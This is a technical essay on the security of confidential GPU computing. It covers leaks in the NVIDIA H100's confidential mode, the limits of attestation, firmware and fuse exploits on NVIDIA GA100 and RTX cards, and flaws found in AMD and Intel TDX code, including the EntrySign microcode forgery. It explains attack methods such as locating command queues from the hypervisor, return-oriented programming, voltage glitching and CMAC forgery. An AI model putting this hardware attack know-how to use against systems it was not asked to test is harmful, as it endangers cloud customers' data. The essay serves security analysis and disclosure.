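These experiments used GPUs several generations older than the H100, which limits the comparison. PixelVault's designers were also outsiders who had to guess how the hardware worked, whereas NVIDIA designed confidential mode itself. Zhu's team replaced the code on one of the GPU's auxiliary processors so that it could read and write the server's main memory, and the H100's signature checks are meant to block such replacements. But the argument about the boundary still applies. Firmware sets up the H100's firewall, and NVIDIA can change that firmware, so a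 finding about one release may not hold for the next.

### Working from the open parts

Researchers studied the H100 mainly through NVIDIA's kernel driver, the system's only open-source component according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The driver runs inside the confidential VM and handles commands before it encrypts them. The researchers added code to record each command the driver sent to the GPU System Processor (GSP), along with the reply. The commands appeared in the log as numeric codes, so the researchers extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit and used them to label the log.

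They could not modify the CUDA driver in the same way. Earlier research had found that the driver relies on OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, so they made the system load their own version and recorded the calls to it. They consulted NVIDIA's patents to learn what happens inside the GPU. A slide from the 2026 presentation by Gu and colleagues describes the method as inferring the unknown from the known.

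They also looked at the system from the operator's side by printing the contents of the shared memory from the hypervisor. A compromised host could observe any leak they found this way.

With this approach, the researchers could not see how the GSP checks and starts SEC2, the processor that verifies signed commands, or how NVIDIA installs and updates SEC2's firmware. They suppose that the process relies on signature checks, as it does for the other engines. Patents are weak evidence on such points because a patent describes a design that a company wanted to protect, and the company may have shipped a different one.

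The researchers scanned the H100's control registers in both normal and confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads, or roughly 333,000, returned a value. In confidential mode only 1,042 did, so the firewall evidently hides nearly everything the host could otherwise read.

However, a zero in the scan may mean either that a register is hidden or that no register exists at that address. The scan also only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can write to. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why managing the GPU requires them.

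### What a compromised host can see

Gu and colleagues followed six paths by which commands and data cross between the confidential VM and the GPU.

| Path | What crosses it | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Queue positions, message headers, sometimes the type of command |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Possibly whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing |
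| Fault reports | Records of failed memory accesses | When a new report arrives |
| Page management | Commands for moving and mapping memory pages | Fixed set-up commands, with their queue positions and completion signals |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed GPU memory | The commands and the completion signals |
| CUDA | The model, the customer's data and the programs that process them | Largely unknown |

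The clearest leak is in the commands that the driver sends to the GSP through queues in shared memory. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number and the number of queue slots the command takes up. When a command takes up more than one slot, an observer can work out its type with high accuracy, presumably because few types are that long.

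A hostile operator would first have to find these queues somewhere in the VM's memory, and NVIDIA's layout makes that easy. The location of every part of the queues is in a table of 129 addresses, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. The host can therefore go through memory one 4,096-byte page at a time, looking for an address *a* where

*M*(*a*) = *a*

with *M*(*a*) standing for the 64-bit value stored at *a*. The page that passes this test is the table. From there the researchers reached the queues and read the headers from the hypervisor, so this leak is confirmed. An operator would learn what kind of management work the GPU is doing and when, but would not get the contents of the commands. The researchers recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers too.

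Fault reports leak less. The GSP encrypts each report, but the driver detects new ones through a register that the host can also read. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* rates the risk as low because memory faults are infrequent.

The timing evidence is more tentative. The researchers timed all 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the GSP over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about equally long, because the fixed time needed to send a command exceeded the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone who timed the transfers from outside could probably tell large ones from small ones, but the researchers do not report recovering a secret this way. Most of a model's weights also travel through the copy engines instead. The researchers propose making every transfer take equally long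 or adding random delays.

Timing can still leak information about a GPU's activity. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs in one server. The attacker repeatedly timed reads of its own buffer in the server's main memory. The reads slowed whenever the victim's GPU wrote to many different memory pages, because both GPUs used the same memory controller.

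The attacker could estimate the length of a language model's answer from how long each slowdown lasted, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. For models whose refusals were shorter than their other answers, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. The attack worked only on models that wrote steadily to main memory, and a production serving system with bursty traffic did not leak. Even in favourable conditions, about a third of the attempts on a fresh victim process failed.

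Song and colleagues used other NVIDIA cards and separated the two customers by process, container or user account, so their results don't show that an H100 in confidential mode leaks in this way. They do show that an attacker can learn something private about data without seeing it, even in encrypted form. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers to guard against such attacks. But the benchmark could still take measurements with the GPU's global timer, which Song's attacker used. A hostile host also has its own timers, so it wouldn't need the GPU's.

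### What a compromised host might be able to change

The host can both read and write the shared memory. If it altered an encrypted command, the command would fail its integrity check, but the positions that determine where the GSP reads next are unprotected. Gu and colleagues argue that a host could change them to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. They do not describe carrying out such an attack, and it may not work. If the GSP numbers its messages the way the copy engines do, a command that arrives out of sequence should fail the check. Whether the GSP does this depends on firmware they could not read.

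The queue through which the driver sets up page management has a similar weakness. The driver signs the commands but not the queue positions, and it encrypts neither. A host could point the queue at its own commands, which SEC2 should reject because they lack a valid signature. In 2025 the researchers classed this as denial of service, which the threat model excludes. In the 2026 version they say it exposes information and could partly undermine correct execution. The change seems to come from a stricter reading of the same evidence.

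A more specific concern is that the host could interfere with memory erasure. When the VM frees a large block of GPU memory, the driver divides the erasure into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command for each. SEC2 signals after erasing each chunk, and again when the whole block is erased. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so these signals are unprotected and the host could tamper with them. A forged signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that SEC2 had not finished erasing. Other customers should still be safe, because the GPU erases all of its protected memory when it resets. The researchers don't know why NVIDIA built SEC2 without encryption, and say the company needs to clarify this.

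NVIDIA is apparently still changing this part of the design. Earlier drivers signed erasure commands with the same key as page-management commands. Newer drivers have a signing key and an encryption key just for erasure commands, but do not yet use the encryption key. The researchers guess that NVIDIA intends to encrypt the erasure commands eventually.

The staging buffer causes most of these problems. NVIDIA's engineers have to decide whether to encrypt or sign each header, signal and command that passes through it, and anything they overlook is exposed. Encrypting the whole PCIe link would spare them many of those decisions.

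### The path that carries the model

The CUDA path matters most to customers because it carries the weights, prompts and answers. It is also the path the researchers could see least. Their record of OpenSSL calls shows which keys the CUDA driver uses, but not what the driver does between calls.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* lists five kinds of data that need protection on this path:

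- the customer's own data, including weights
- the code of the programs that run on the GPU
- the arguments passed to each program
- the settings for launching a program, such as how much memory it needs
- the command queues

The researchers think that the copy engines protect the data and code, and that SEC2 may fetch and decrypt the arguments and launch settings. They call all of this speculation.

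Overall, they conclude that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They report no case of weights or prompts crossing the PCIe link in plaintext. A later test supports this more directly, though on a Blackwell B200 rather than an H100. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU and counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function. Those calls processed 8.44 GiB in total, slightly more than the data itself, so the GPU very probably encrypted everything in that copy.

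The same benchmark is weaker evidence about command encryption. Each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to an encrypted command channel. They were measuring speed and assumed the system was secure. Encryption would explain the delay, but the delay does not show which fields the driver encrypts.

Descriptions of confidential mode tend to go further than this evidence supports. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), another performance study, describes all command buffers, GPU programs and data transfers over PCIe as encrypted and authenticated. That is too strong for the H100, where the host can read SEC2's set-up commands and some completion signals have no protection.

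Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper includes no reply from NVIDIA, and the company does not appear to have responded publicly. It is unclear whether NVIDIA considers the readable headers and unprotected signals to be flaws it should fix or acceptable leaks.

### What a cloud customer can check

The IBM and Ohio State researchers had access to the hypervisor, which cloud customers do not have. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, describes work done with a customer's access. CENSUS used Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s through a private preview programme, and tried to verify as many layers as it could.

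A hash that matches the maker's value shows only that the machine loaded the maker's file. If the component's source code is public and its build is reproducible, a customer can also compile it and compare the hashes to check that the running code came from that source.

| Component | Compare its hash with an expected value? | Rebuild it from source? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's quoting enclave, which signs the CPU's attestation reports | Yes | Yes, and the hash matched |
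| The VM's start-up firmware, from Google | Yes, with Google's tool | No |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the VM from the hypervisor | Yes, if somebody supplies the expected value | No official method in April 2025 |
| The H100's firmware | Yes, with NVIDIA's reference measurements | No |

Only the quoting enclave passed both checks. CENSUS had to treat the TDX module's hash as a black box, and noted that trusting Google's start-up firmware meant either accepting it blindly or doing a great deal of reverse engineering. The H100's firmware presents the same problem, because customers have no source code to compare with the hashes in the GPU's report.

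CENSUS also had to link the CPU and GPU checks itself, because Intel's service for checking both together did not work on Google's machines at the time. CENSUS had its server create a certificate and put the certificate's hash in the CPU's signed report. The client then requested the GPU's report over a connection that used the same certificate, which showed that the report came through the VM the client had just verified.

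Relying on a vendor's online service also carries risks. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS advises customers to compare the service's answer with the original report. Because Intel controls the signing keys, it could also validly sign a false report, although CENSUS considers this unlikely.

CENSUS found that the driver's key store has 112 slots, of which 44 are in use. Gu and colleagues also found 44 keys. This agreement is reassuring about the driver but weak evidence about the GPU, because both teams probably got the number from the same open-source code.

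CENSUS concludes that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. The customer must still rely solely on NVIDIA's assurance that the H100's approved firmware is sound.

### The argument over secrecy

NVIDIA says it encrypts its firmware to hinder attackers looking for flaws, which is a reasonable motive. Someone who finds a flaw in published code may sell or use it, and many operators will be slow to install the fix. Firmware also presumably contains details of the chip's design that would help competitors. Even the IBM and Ohio State study gives secrecy some support, because its method for finding the command queues is now available to hostile operators as well as to NVIDIA's engineers.

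The security of confidential mode isn't supposed to depend on keeping the firmware secret. The encryption method is public, and the session keys protect the data. If the firmware were free of serious flaws, publishing it would not expose anyone's model. The argument over publishing it is therefore mostly about who would find the flaws first.

Closed code probably hinders defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers. A government or a well-funded criminal group can spend years on reverse engineering or try to steal the source code, which academic researchers and customers usually can't do. Defenders also have a larger task, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while showing that the protection holds requires examining everything it relies on. Gu and colleagues could demonstrate leaks from outside, but no number of such experiments could have shown that the GSP's firmware has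 no back door or serious bug.

The confirmed leaks came mainly from traffic to and from the driver that NVIDIA has open-sourced. This suggests that outsiders find real weaknesses when they have something to inspect, though not that the closed parts are worse. In this case, they reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA could also disclose a good deal without publishing the firmware. Listing the 1,042 readable register fields would give away very little, since a hostile host can already read their values and experiment with them. There seems to be no security reason to withhold that list. The case for publishing the full source code is less clear, because the commercial cost could be large. As a compromise, NVIDIA could let selected reviewers read the code under a confidentiality agreement, as AMD and Intel have done with Google. Customers would then have to trust the reviewers, and they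 would need some way to check that their GPU runs the reviewed version.

Outsiders have already read some of NVIDIA's encrypted firmware and found flaws in it, so encryption does not guarantee that the firmware will stay secret.

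## What appeared when NVIDIA's encrypted firmware was read

The outsiders who read this firmware mostly wanted more memory from a cheap card. NVIDIA launched the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, using the same GA100 chip as its A100 data-centre GPU. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that one version of the card has 80 GB of memory, but its owner can use only 8 GB. It also uses 70 of the chip's 128 main processing units, while an A100 uses 108.

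These cards had little use after Ethereum mining ended, but by 2026 memory was scarce and expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August that a program called CMP Unlocker could increase an 8 GB card's memory to 64 GB, and a 10 GB card's to 40 GB, without changing the hardware. The card cost about $250.

### A guessable test key

*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, described how a group of researchers had lifted the restrictions. They first loaded several versions of the mining card's firmware onto an engineering sample of the A100 and concluded from the results that firmware imposed the restrictions. They then compared the two products' firmware files.

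NVIDIA ships every piece of GA100 firmware in two versions, one for production and one for testing. It encrypts and signs each version with its own set of keys. The researchers noticed that the firmware stored on the card used a weak form of AES encryption, called ECB. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and ECB encrypts each block *P*ᵢ separately with the key *K*:

*C*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *P*ᵢ)

Identical blocks of code therefore produce identical blocks of ciphertext. The stronger CBC form first combines each block with the ciphertext before it, which hides the repetition:

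*C*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)

NVIDIA had filled the unused space at the end of its code with zeros, so the same ciphertext kept appearing in the same places. The researchers could infer that this ciphertext stood for zeros. They could then test any guess at the key by encrypting a block of zeros with it and comparing the result with the repeated ciphertext.

The researchers soon guessed NVIDIA's test key because it was a simple variation on a widely used constant. They could not have guessed a properly random key, since even the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), far too many to try.

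The production encryption key apparently stayed secret, but the researchers didn't need it because the test version of the firmware used a weak key. The two versions presumably come from nearly the same source code, so anyone who can read the test version knows most of what is in the production version.

It is hard to say how long the encryption delayed attackers. The card was five years old when the unlocking program appeared, but few people had much reason to attack it before memory prices rose.

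### An overflow in signed code

The chip still checked the firmware's signature, so being able to read the firmware did not let anyone alter it. The researchers needed a bug in code that NVIDIA had already signed, and they found one in booter_load, a module that runs on one of the GPU's Falcon processors.

Falcons are small controllers that NVIDIA uses in many products, including its GPUs and the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Some have their own AES hardware. vbe0201 explains in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that these Falcons reserve certain registers and system resources for signed code. An attacker who takes over a signed module can therefore reach registers and resources that ordinary software cannot.

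The mistake was an overflow, the same general type of bug that NVIDIA's researchers found in the BMC's login code. The excess data can overwrite a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current routine ends.

Krohn's group exploited the overflow with return-oriented programming, in which the attacker writes a series of return addresses, each pointing to a short piece of code already in the module. The processor runs these pieces in the order the attacker chose. Every instruction is NVIDIA's own and was covered by a valid signature, but together they do something NVIDIA never intended. The attacker has to know which instructions are at which addresses, and the decrypted code helped the group find them.

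Compilers often defend against overflows with a *canary*, a value that a routine places in front of the return address and checks for changes before returning. This defence was not enough on NVIDIA's chip either. Jon Pry, another researcher, had written a paper on defeating it in a GPU's security processor, and Kate (2026) credits that paper in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* as a basis for her own work on the GA100.

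### Changing permanent fuses

Kate, an engineer who publishes under that name alone, attacked the chip's fuses instead of its firmware. The software method unlocked no more than 64 GB on the 8 GB model, and fuses blocked another 16 GB on most of the cards Kate tested. Krohn's group had therefore been only partly right to conclude that fuses were not responsible for the mining card's limits.

Kate used voltage fault injection, a technique known since the early 2000s. A very short drop in a chip's supply voltage can make one circuit misread a value or skip a check while the rest of the chip keeps working. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost of her circuit board at $8 to $10. She used the board to disrupt the GA100's fuse controller, which let her blow fuses of her choice long after the factory should have locked them.

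She could not restore a blown fuse. The attack worked because some of NVIDIA's fuses loosen restrictions when they blow. Let *f* be the set of fuses that have blown on a chip, and *A*(*f*) everything that the chip then permits. A safe design follows the rule

if *f* ⊆ *f*′, then *A*(*f*′) ⊆ *A*(*f*)

Under this rule, blowing more fuses can remove permissions but never add them. An attacker who could blow every fuse on a chip that follows the rule might destroy the chip but would gain no access. Kate found several functions on the GA100 that break the rule. She argues that a blown fuse "should always induce a more restrictive state" because nobody can economically reverse it.

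Nine of the ten cards she examined had a full 80 GB of working memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. Her unlocked cards had between 120 and 126 working processing units. In a half-precision arithmetic test, one of them reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, 18% more than the 72.5 trillion of an ordinary A100.

According to Ernicke, the method requires soldering and between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can ruin the card. He also points out that results from ten cards are weak evidence about all the others, and that they don't show whether NVIDIA disabled a given part because of a defect or to differentiate its products.

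Leong says the attack also briefly bypasses secure boot. In her summary, Kate claims only that an operator can blow arbitrary fuses. That is still serious because, as she notes, NVIDIA uses fuses for security features as well as for dividing one chip into products.

Kate told NVIDIA's product security team about the vulnerability, then published it after another researcher had found the same flaw independently. NVIDIA does not appear to have responded publicly. If the flaw is in the fuse controller's circuits, a firmware update probably can't remove it from chips already sold.

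### The exploit on RTX cards

Between the two GA100 attacks, a firmware exploit appeared for three generations of NVIDIA's consumer cards. Harper (2026) described it in *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* as breaching the barrier between these cards and NVIDIA's professional ones.

The barrier was a speed limit, which TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026) places in the tensor cores. GPUs for AI use these units to multiply numbers in a compact 16-bit format, often adding up the results in a more precise 32-bit format. On the consumer cards, multiplication with 32-bit addition ran at half the speed of multiplication with 16-bit addition. The professional cards of the first two generations had no such limit.

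Lifting the limit doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate for this operation and made matrix arithmetic on the RTX 3090 Ti up to 80% faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. Real workloads gained much less. A chatbot wrote its answers at about the same speed, because that speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Three separate projects offered the unlock, so more than one group already knew how to do it.

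The RTX 40 series and the H100 both went on sale in 2022, so the year's exploits are hard to dismiss as a problem only with old chips.

### How far this applies to the H100

Krohn's and Kate's work and the RTX exploit unlocked features but did not steal customer data. The GA100 predates GPU confidential mode, so there was no confidential VM to break into and no attestation to defeat. None of these attacks was demonstrated on Hopper or Blackwell, the generations that have confidential mode.

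The start-up process has also changed. The overflow was in a module from the older process, used before the Foundation Security Processor took over checking the firmware. The same bug may not exist on the H100, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. But outsiders can't confirm that Hopper's start-up firmware is free of comparable bugs.

Hopper's firmware has had at least one flaw that a tenant could trigger from inside a rented machine. Mondoo's *CVE-2024-0141* describes a vulnerability in the firmware of eight-GPU Hopper servers. A tenant with access to the GPU could write to an unsupported register and put the system into a bad state. The published rating lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. This is much less serious than control of a signed program, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service.

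The GA100 work is relevant to cloud customers even though the attackers worked on their own machines. An owner can install any driver, reset the card as often as necessary and solder wires to it. In a cloud, the operator is the owner, and confidential mode is meant to defend against a hostile operator. The H100 therefore has to withstand attacks that require control of the machine.

NVIDIA says its protection covers basic physical attacks and excludes sophisticated ones, but voltage faults are harder to classify as either. A board that costs less than $10 looks basic, but using it takes skill and patience. An operator could also carry out the attack before any customer arrives and keep the altered card in service afterwards.

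Attestation might expose some changes of this kind. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by programming fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels. It warned customers that the repair changes the measurements in the GPU's report, so drivers older than r550.127.05 would fail attestation. An operator who blew the same fuses would presumably change the measurements in the same way. The same may not hold for fuses that the report does not cover, and a dishonest operator could try to blame a mismatch on the repair.

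### A correct report about flawed firmware

The overflow also shows a limit of attestation that is not specific to the GA100. Suppose that NVIDIA releases firmware with an overflow that nobody has noticed, and publishes the firmware's hash as an approved value. A customer rents a GPU that has loaded this firmware, requests an attestation report, finds the approved hash in it and sends the model's weights.

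An hour later the operator sends *F* an overlong message and uses return-oriented programming to take control of it. The worried customer requests a second report. It also contains *h* and is still correct, because the GPU did load *F* and the operator has not changed a byte of it.

The reason is that a program's behaviour depends on its state as well as its code. Let *s* be the contents of the firmware's working memory and *x* the next message it receives. Running the firmware on this message produces a new state:

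*s*′ = *F*(*s*, *x*)

An ordinary message leads to a state *s*′ that NVIDIA's engineers intended. An overflow means that some message *x*\* leads to a state they did not intend, in which the attacker chooses what happens next. The hash H(*F*) depends only on the code, not on *s* or *x*, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

The GPU's report includes some values that can change after start-up, such as the state of security settings, so it would reveal an attacker who altered one of them. It does not record everything in the firmware's memory, and a full record would be of little use to a customer who doesn't know what the memory of healthy firmware should contain. An attacker who took over the engine that produces the reports might also sign false values with a genuine key.

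A customer who receives a good report may want to conclude four different things from it.

| Claim | Does attestation support it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU | Yes | NVIDIA's certificates are sound and the device's private key has not leaked |
| The GPU loaded firmware that NVIDIA approved | Yes | The start-up code measured the firmware correctly |
| The approved firmware has no serious flaws | No | NVIDIA's development and testing, and outside review where it is possible |
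| The firmware is still behaving as written | Only in part | No successful attack since it loaded, or an attack that changed something the report measures |

Even the first claim is limited, because Kate's altered cards still contain genuine NVIDIA chips, but with settings that NVIDIA never sold in any product.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items in the current version of the result that customers receive for each GPU. Many concern certificates, signatures and matching version numbers. Others show whether the measurements agree with the reference values, whether secure boot is on and whether the debugging facilities are off. None shows whether the firmware is free of flaws, which a signature check cannot establish.

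NVIDIA says it generates the reference measurements as part of building the driver and the VBIOS. Every build therefore has matching hashes, whether or not it contains a bug.

NVIDIA claims more for attestation when describing it to customers. It calls attestation "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", and promises NVIDIA customers "absolute trust" in the heading above. "Authentic" and "unmodified" correspond fairly well to the first two claims. "Operating as intended" suggests the fourth, which the attestation report cannot establish because it would look the same before and after an exploit. The confirmation is also not independent of NVIDIA, which supplies the approved values.

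A failed check, however, is informative. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists wrong settings, altered software, an altered device and harmful activity as possible causes of a measurement mismatch. It tells the user to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and if the mismatch remains, to stop using the device and inform the machine's owner. This advice is sensible for accidental faults, but confidential computing is designed for cases where the owner may be the attacker.

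### Updates, revocation and rollback protection

Once NVIDIA learns of the overflow in *F*, it can release a corrected version, *F*′. The update removes one known bug, but the customer still has to trust the rest of the code. *F* also keeps its valid signature. A hostile operator has a reason to keep loading the old version, just as the owner of a mining card can keep whichever old file allows the exploit to work.

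Once NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind *F*'s reference measurements, the customer's verifier has a reason to reject *F*. The verifier includes a fresh random number in its query about the certificate, so the host cannot answer with a favourable reply saved from before the revocation.

NVIDIA can also mark a certificate as on hold, which in ordinary certificate practice means a suspension that the issuer may later lift. NVIDIA provides a separate warning for this case, so a customer's software needs a rule for handling it. A program that checks only the overall result might miss the warning. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix lists the status of the reference measurements for each supported release.

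The chip itself enforces rollback protection. Once *F*′ raises the chip's stored minimum version above that of *F*, the chip refuses *F*, even if the customer never checks a report. But the operator has to install *F*′ first, and a hostile operator may not. In that case, revocation still helps, because a verifier that has the revocation data will reject a GPU running *F*. NVIDIA says only that going back from version 1.8.0 of the H100's firmware package is "not supported", which leaves unclear whether fuses enforce the limit.

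If fuses do store the minimum version, rollback protection also depends on the chip reading them correctly. Kate reports that her voltage faults could make the GA100 read all of its fuses as zero. A chip in that condition might also read its minimum version as zero and accept firmware it should refuse. Nobody appears to have shown this on an H100, but it is a reason to treat rollback protection as weaker against an operator who can tamper with the hardware than against one who can only use software.

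A flaw may also have let an attacker steal the key that signs reports. On the H100, this key depends on the measured firmware, so the GPU gets a new key when it runs *F*′. The stolen key still works for reports about *F* but should not work for reports about *F*′, because the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the report. Once NVIDIA revokes the reference measurements for *F*, the stolen key is of little use.

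This recovery fails if the attacker obtains the secret that the factory burned into the fuses. The attacker could then presumably derive the signing key for any firmware version, and no update can change the secret. NVIDIA would have to revoke that GPU's certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using a device with a revoked certificate and get a replacement.

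These measures begin only when NVIDIA learns of the flaw. Until then, *F* remains the newest release and its hash stays on the approved list. An attacker who finds the overflow and keeps it secret can use it against customers who have followed every instruction.

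## Google's examinations of AMD and Intel security code

GPU confidential mode depends on closed code in the CPU as well as on NVIDIA's firmware. The NVIDIA driver keeps its session keys in the confidential VM's private memory, so a host that could read that memory would get the model without attacking the GPU. Outsiders know more about this CPU code than about NVIDIA's firmware, because AMD and Intel have shown much of it to Google's security engineers and let them publish the flaws they found. Google researchers have also broken the security of one part of AMD's processors without AMD's invitation.

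### Reviews by invitation

Google began by reviewing the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM processor inside AMD's server chips. It checks the server's first start-up code and manages the keys that encrypt each confidential VM's memory. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes that review. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) covers the first version of TDX.

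Intel then extended TDX, partly to support live migration, in which a cloud provider moves a running confidential VM from one server to another. A Microsoft team examined the new version with Intel's engineers, and *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. Google examined TDX again in 2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that work.

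| Code | Reviewer | Time | What the reviewers had | Confirmed flaws | Highest severity score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure Processor, third-generation EPYC | Google | Several months | Source code and production chips | 19 | Not stated |
| Intel TDX 1.0 | Google | Nine months | Source code of the main components, no test machines | 10 | 9.3 |
| Intel TDX 1.5 | Microsoft | Four months | Source code and an emulator that Microsoft wrote | 6 | 7.9 |
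| Intel TDX 1.5 | Google | Five months | Source code and a server with TDX | 5 | 7.9 |

Forshaw (2022) reports 19 flaws and says AMD fixed them all. One let a hostile hypervisor read a confidential VM's memory using a malicious PCIe device. For each confidential VM, the Secure Processor keeps a page of records, including a flag that sets whether the host may debug the VM. Debugging gives the host the VM's decrypted memory, so the flag is normally off. The firmware did not check that the page was in main memory. Google's team pointed the firmware to a programmable PCIe card instead, which could return any value they chose for each read. The card returned the flag as off while the VM started and as on afterwards, and the firmware then decrypted the VM's memory for the host. AMD's fix makes the firmware reject addresses outside main memory.

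Another flaw leaked memory one byte at a time. The firmware did not clear its scratch buffer between jobs, and the team found a way to make it include leftover bytes when it computed an authentication tag. They arranged to know 15 of the 16 leftover bytes, computed the tag for all 256 possible values of the last one, and checked which matched the firmware's tag. Recovering *n* bytes this way takes at most 256*n* guesses, while guessing them all together could take 256ⁿ. The flaw was in a function for the older SEV modes, which assume a trusted host, but the same firmware also serves SEV-SNP.

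Two of the findings concerned an earlier repair. In 2019 Google had reported a flaw that let an attacker extract a processor's private identity key. The 2022 review showed that AMD's fix was incomplete, although the team could not exploit what remained. They also found that the firmware encrypted its saved keys with the same keystream every time. Suppose an attacker had stolen the old key *k*₁ before the update, and had copies of the encrypted data from before and after it, *c*₁ and *c*₂. The attacker could then calculate the replacement key:

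*k*₂ = *c*₂ ⊕ *c*₁ ⊕ *k*₁

Installing the corrected firmware and generating a new key would not have locked that attacker out.

The worst flaw in TDX 1.0 was in a signed program that sets up TDX. The program mishandled interrupts when it returned control to ordinary software, so untrusted code could run with the program's privileges and compromise every confidential VM on the machine. Intel fixed nine of the ten flaws in code and addressed the tenth by changing its guidance for BIOS developers, all before the processors' production release. Only two of the flaws were memory errors, and most were logic errors, which Aktas and colleagues attributed to the complexity of Intel's processors and of TDX in particular.

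### Two reviews of live migration

Four of the six flaws Microsoft found were in live migration. One let a hostile host forge attestation. The host could start its own malicious VM, export it with an encryption key it controlled, and edit the records from which TDX builds the attestation report. If it copied the values of a customer's VM, the malicious VM would pass the customer's check and receive the customer's secrets. The host could do this with a single server by exporting and importing the VM on the same machine.

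Intel fixed these flaws. Google then found another serious one in the import process, and it was present in the latest production release. An attack using it would go like this:

1. The host starts to import a customer's VM and floods the processor with interrupts. The TDX software handles the VM's settings in pieces and pauses when an interrupt is waiting.
2. During a pause, the host calls a different function, meant for creating new VMs. It asks for debugging to be on and deliberately makes another setting invalid.
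3. The function turns the debug flag on, reaches the invalid setting and returns an error. It does not turn the flag off again.
4. The host resumes the import, and the TDX software does not recheck the flag.
5. The host may now read the key that protects the migration, and uses it to decrypt the VM's memory.

The VM would have passed attestation on its first server before the move, so the customer would already have trusted it with data. Google's team wrote a working exploit that extracted the key. Intel's fix adds a separate state for an import in progress, and the function for new VMs cannot run in that state.

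Intel supplied corrected versions between September and December 2025, and the details became public on 10 February 2026. Google had never enabled live migration for its customers, who can confirm from their attestation reports that it is off. The other four vulnerabilities could leak the TDX software's memory and scored between 4.1 and 4.4. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's account of the review, Valamehr (2026) counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions.

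### EntrySign

In early 2025 Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in the check that AMD processors make before accepting new microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) credits five Google researchers, including Josh Eads, who also worked on both of Google's TDX reviews.

According to Google's explanation, quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2025), AMD's check hashed the microcode file with a function called CMAC. CMAC is designed to compute authentication tags with a secret key and is secure only while attackers don't have the key, but a hash function has to stay secure when everything about it is public.

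AES-CMAC splits a file into 16-byte blocks *M*₁ to *M*ₙ and mixes each one into a running value *X*, which starts at zero:

*X*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *X*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *M*ᵢ)

*E* is AES encryption with the key *K*, and the final value *X*ₙ is the result. (The real algorithm also adds a constant derived from *K* to the last block, which makes no difference to the argument.) Someone who knows *K* can run the last step backwards. They write whatever they like in the other blocks, take the result *T* of a genuine file, and set the last block to

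*M*ₙ = *X*ₙ₋₁ ⊕ *D*(*K*, *T*)

where *D* is AES decryption. The altered file now produces *T* as well. In principle, 16 bytes of filler are therefore enough to make a malicious file match a hash that AMD has already signed.

Every processor that checks microcode this way has to contain *K*, so AMD would have had trouble keeping it secret even if it had not already been public. The researchers noticed that an old Zen 1 processor used an example key from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency, and that AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. A reply on the Openwall list suggests that AMD's engineers did not realise it would matter whether the key was secret, so they thought a standard, tested one was a sensible choice. NVIDIA made a similar mistake with the guessable test key for its mining card, but that key only let outsiders read firmware. TechSpot explains that AMD's key let them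 forge signatures and load their own microcode.

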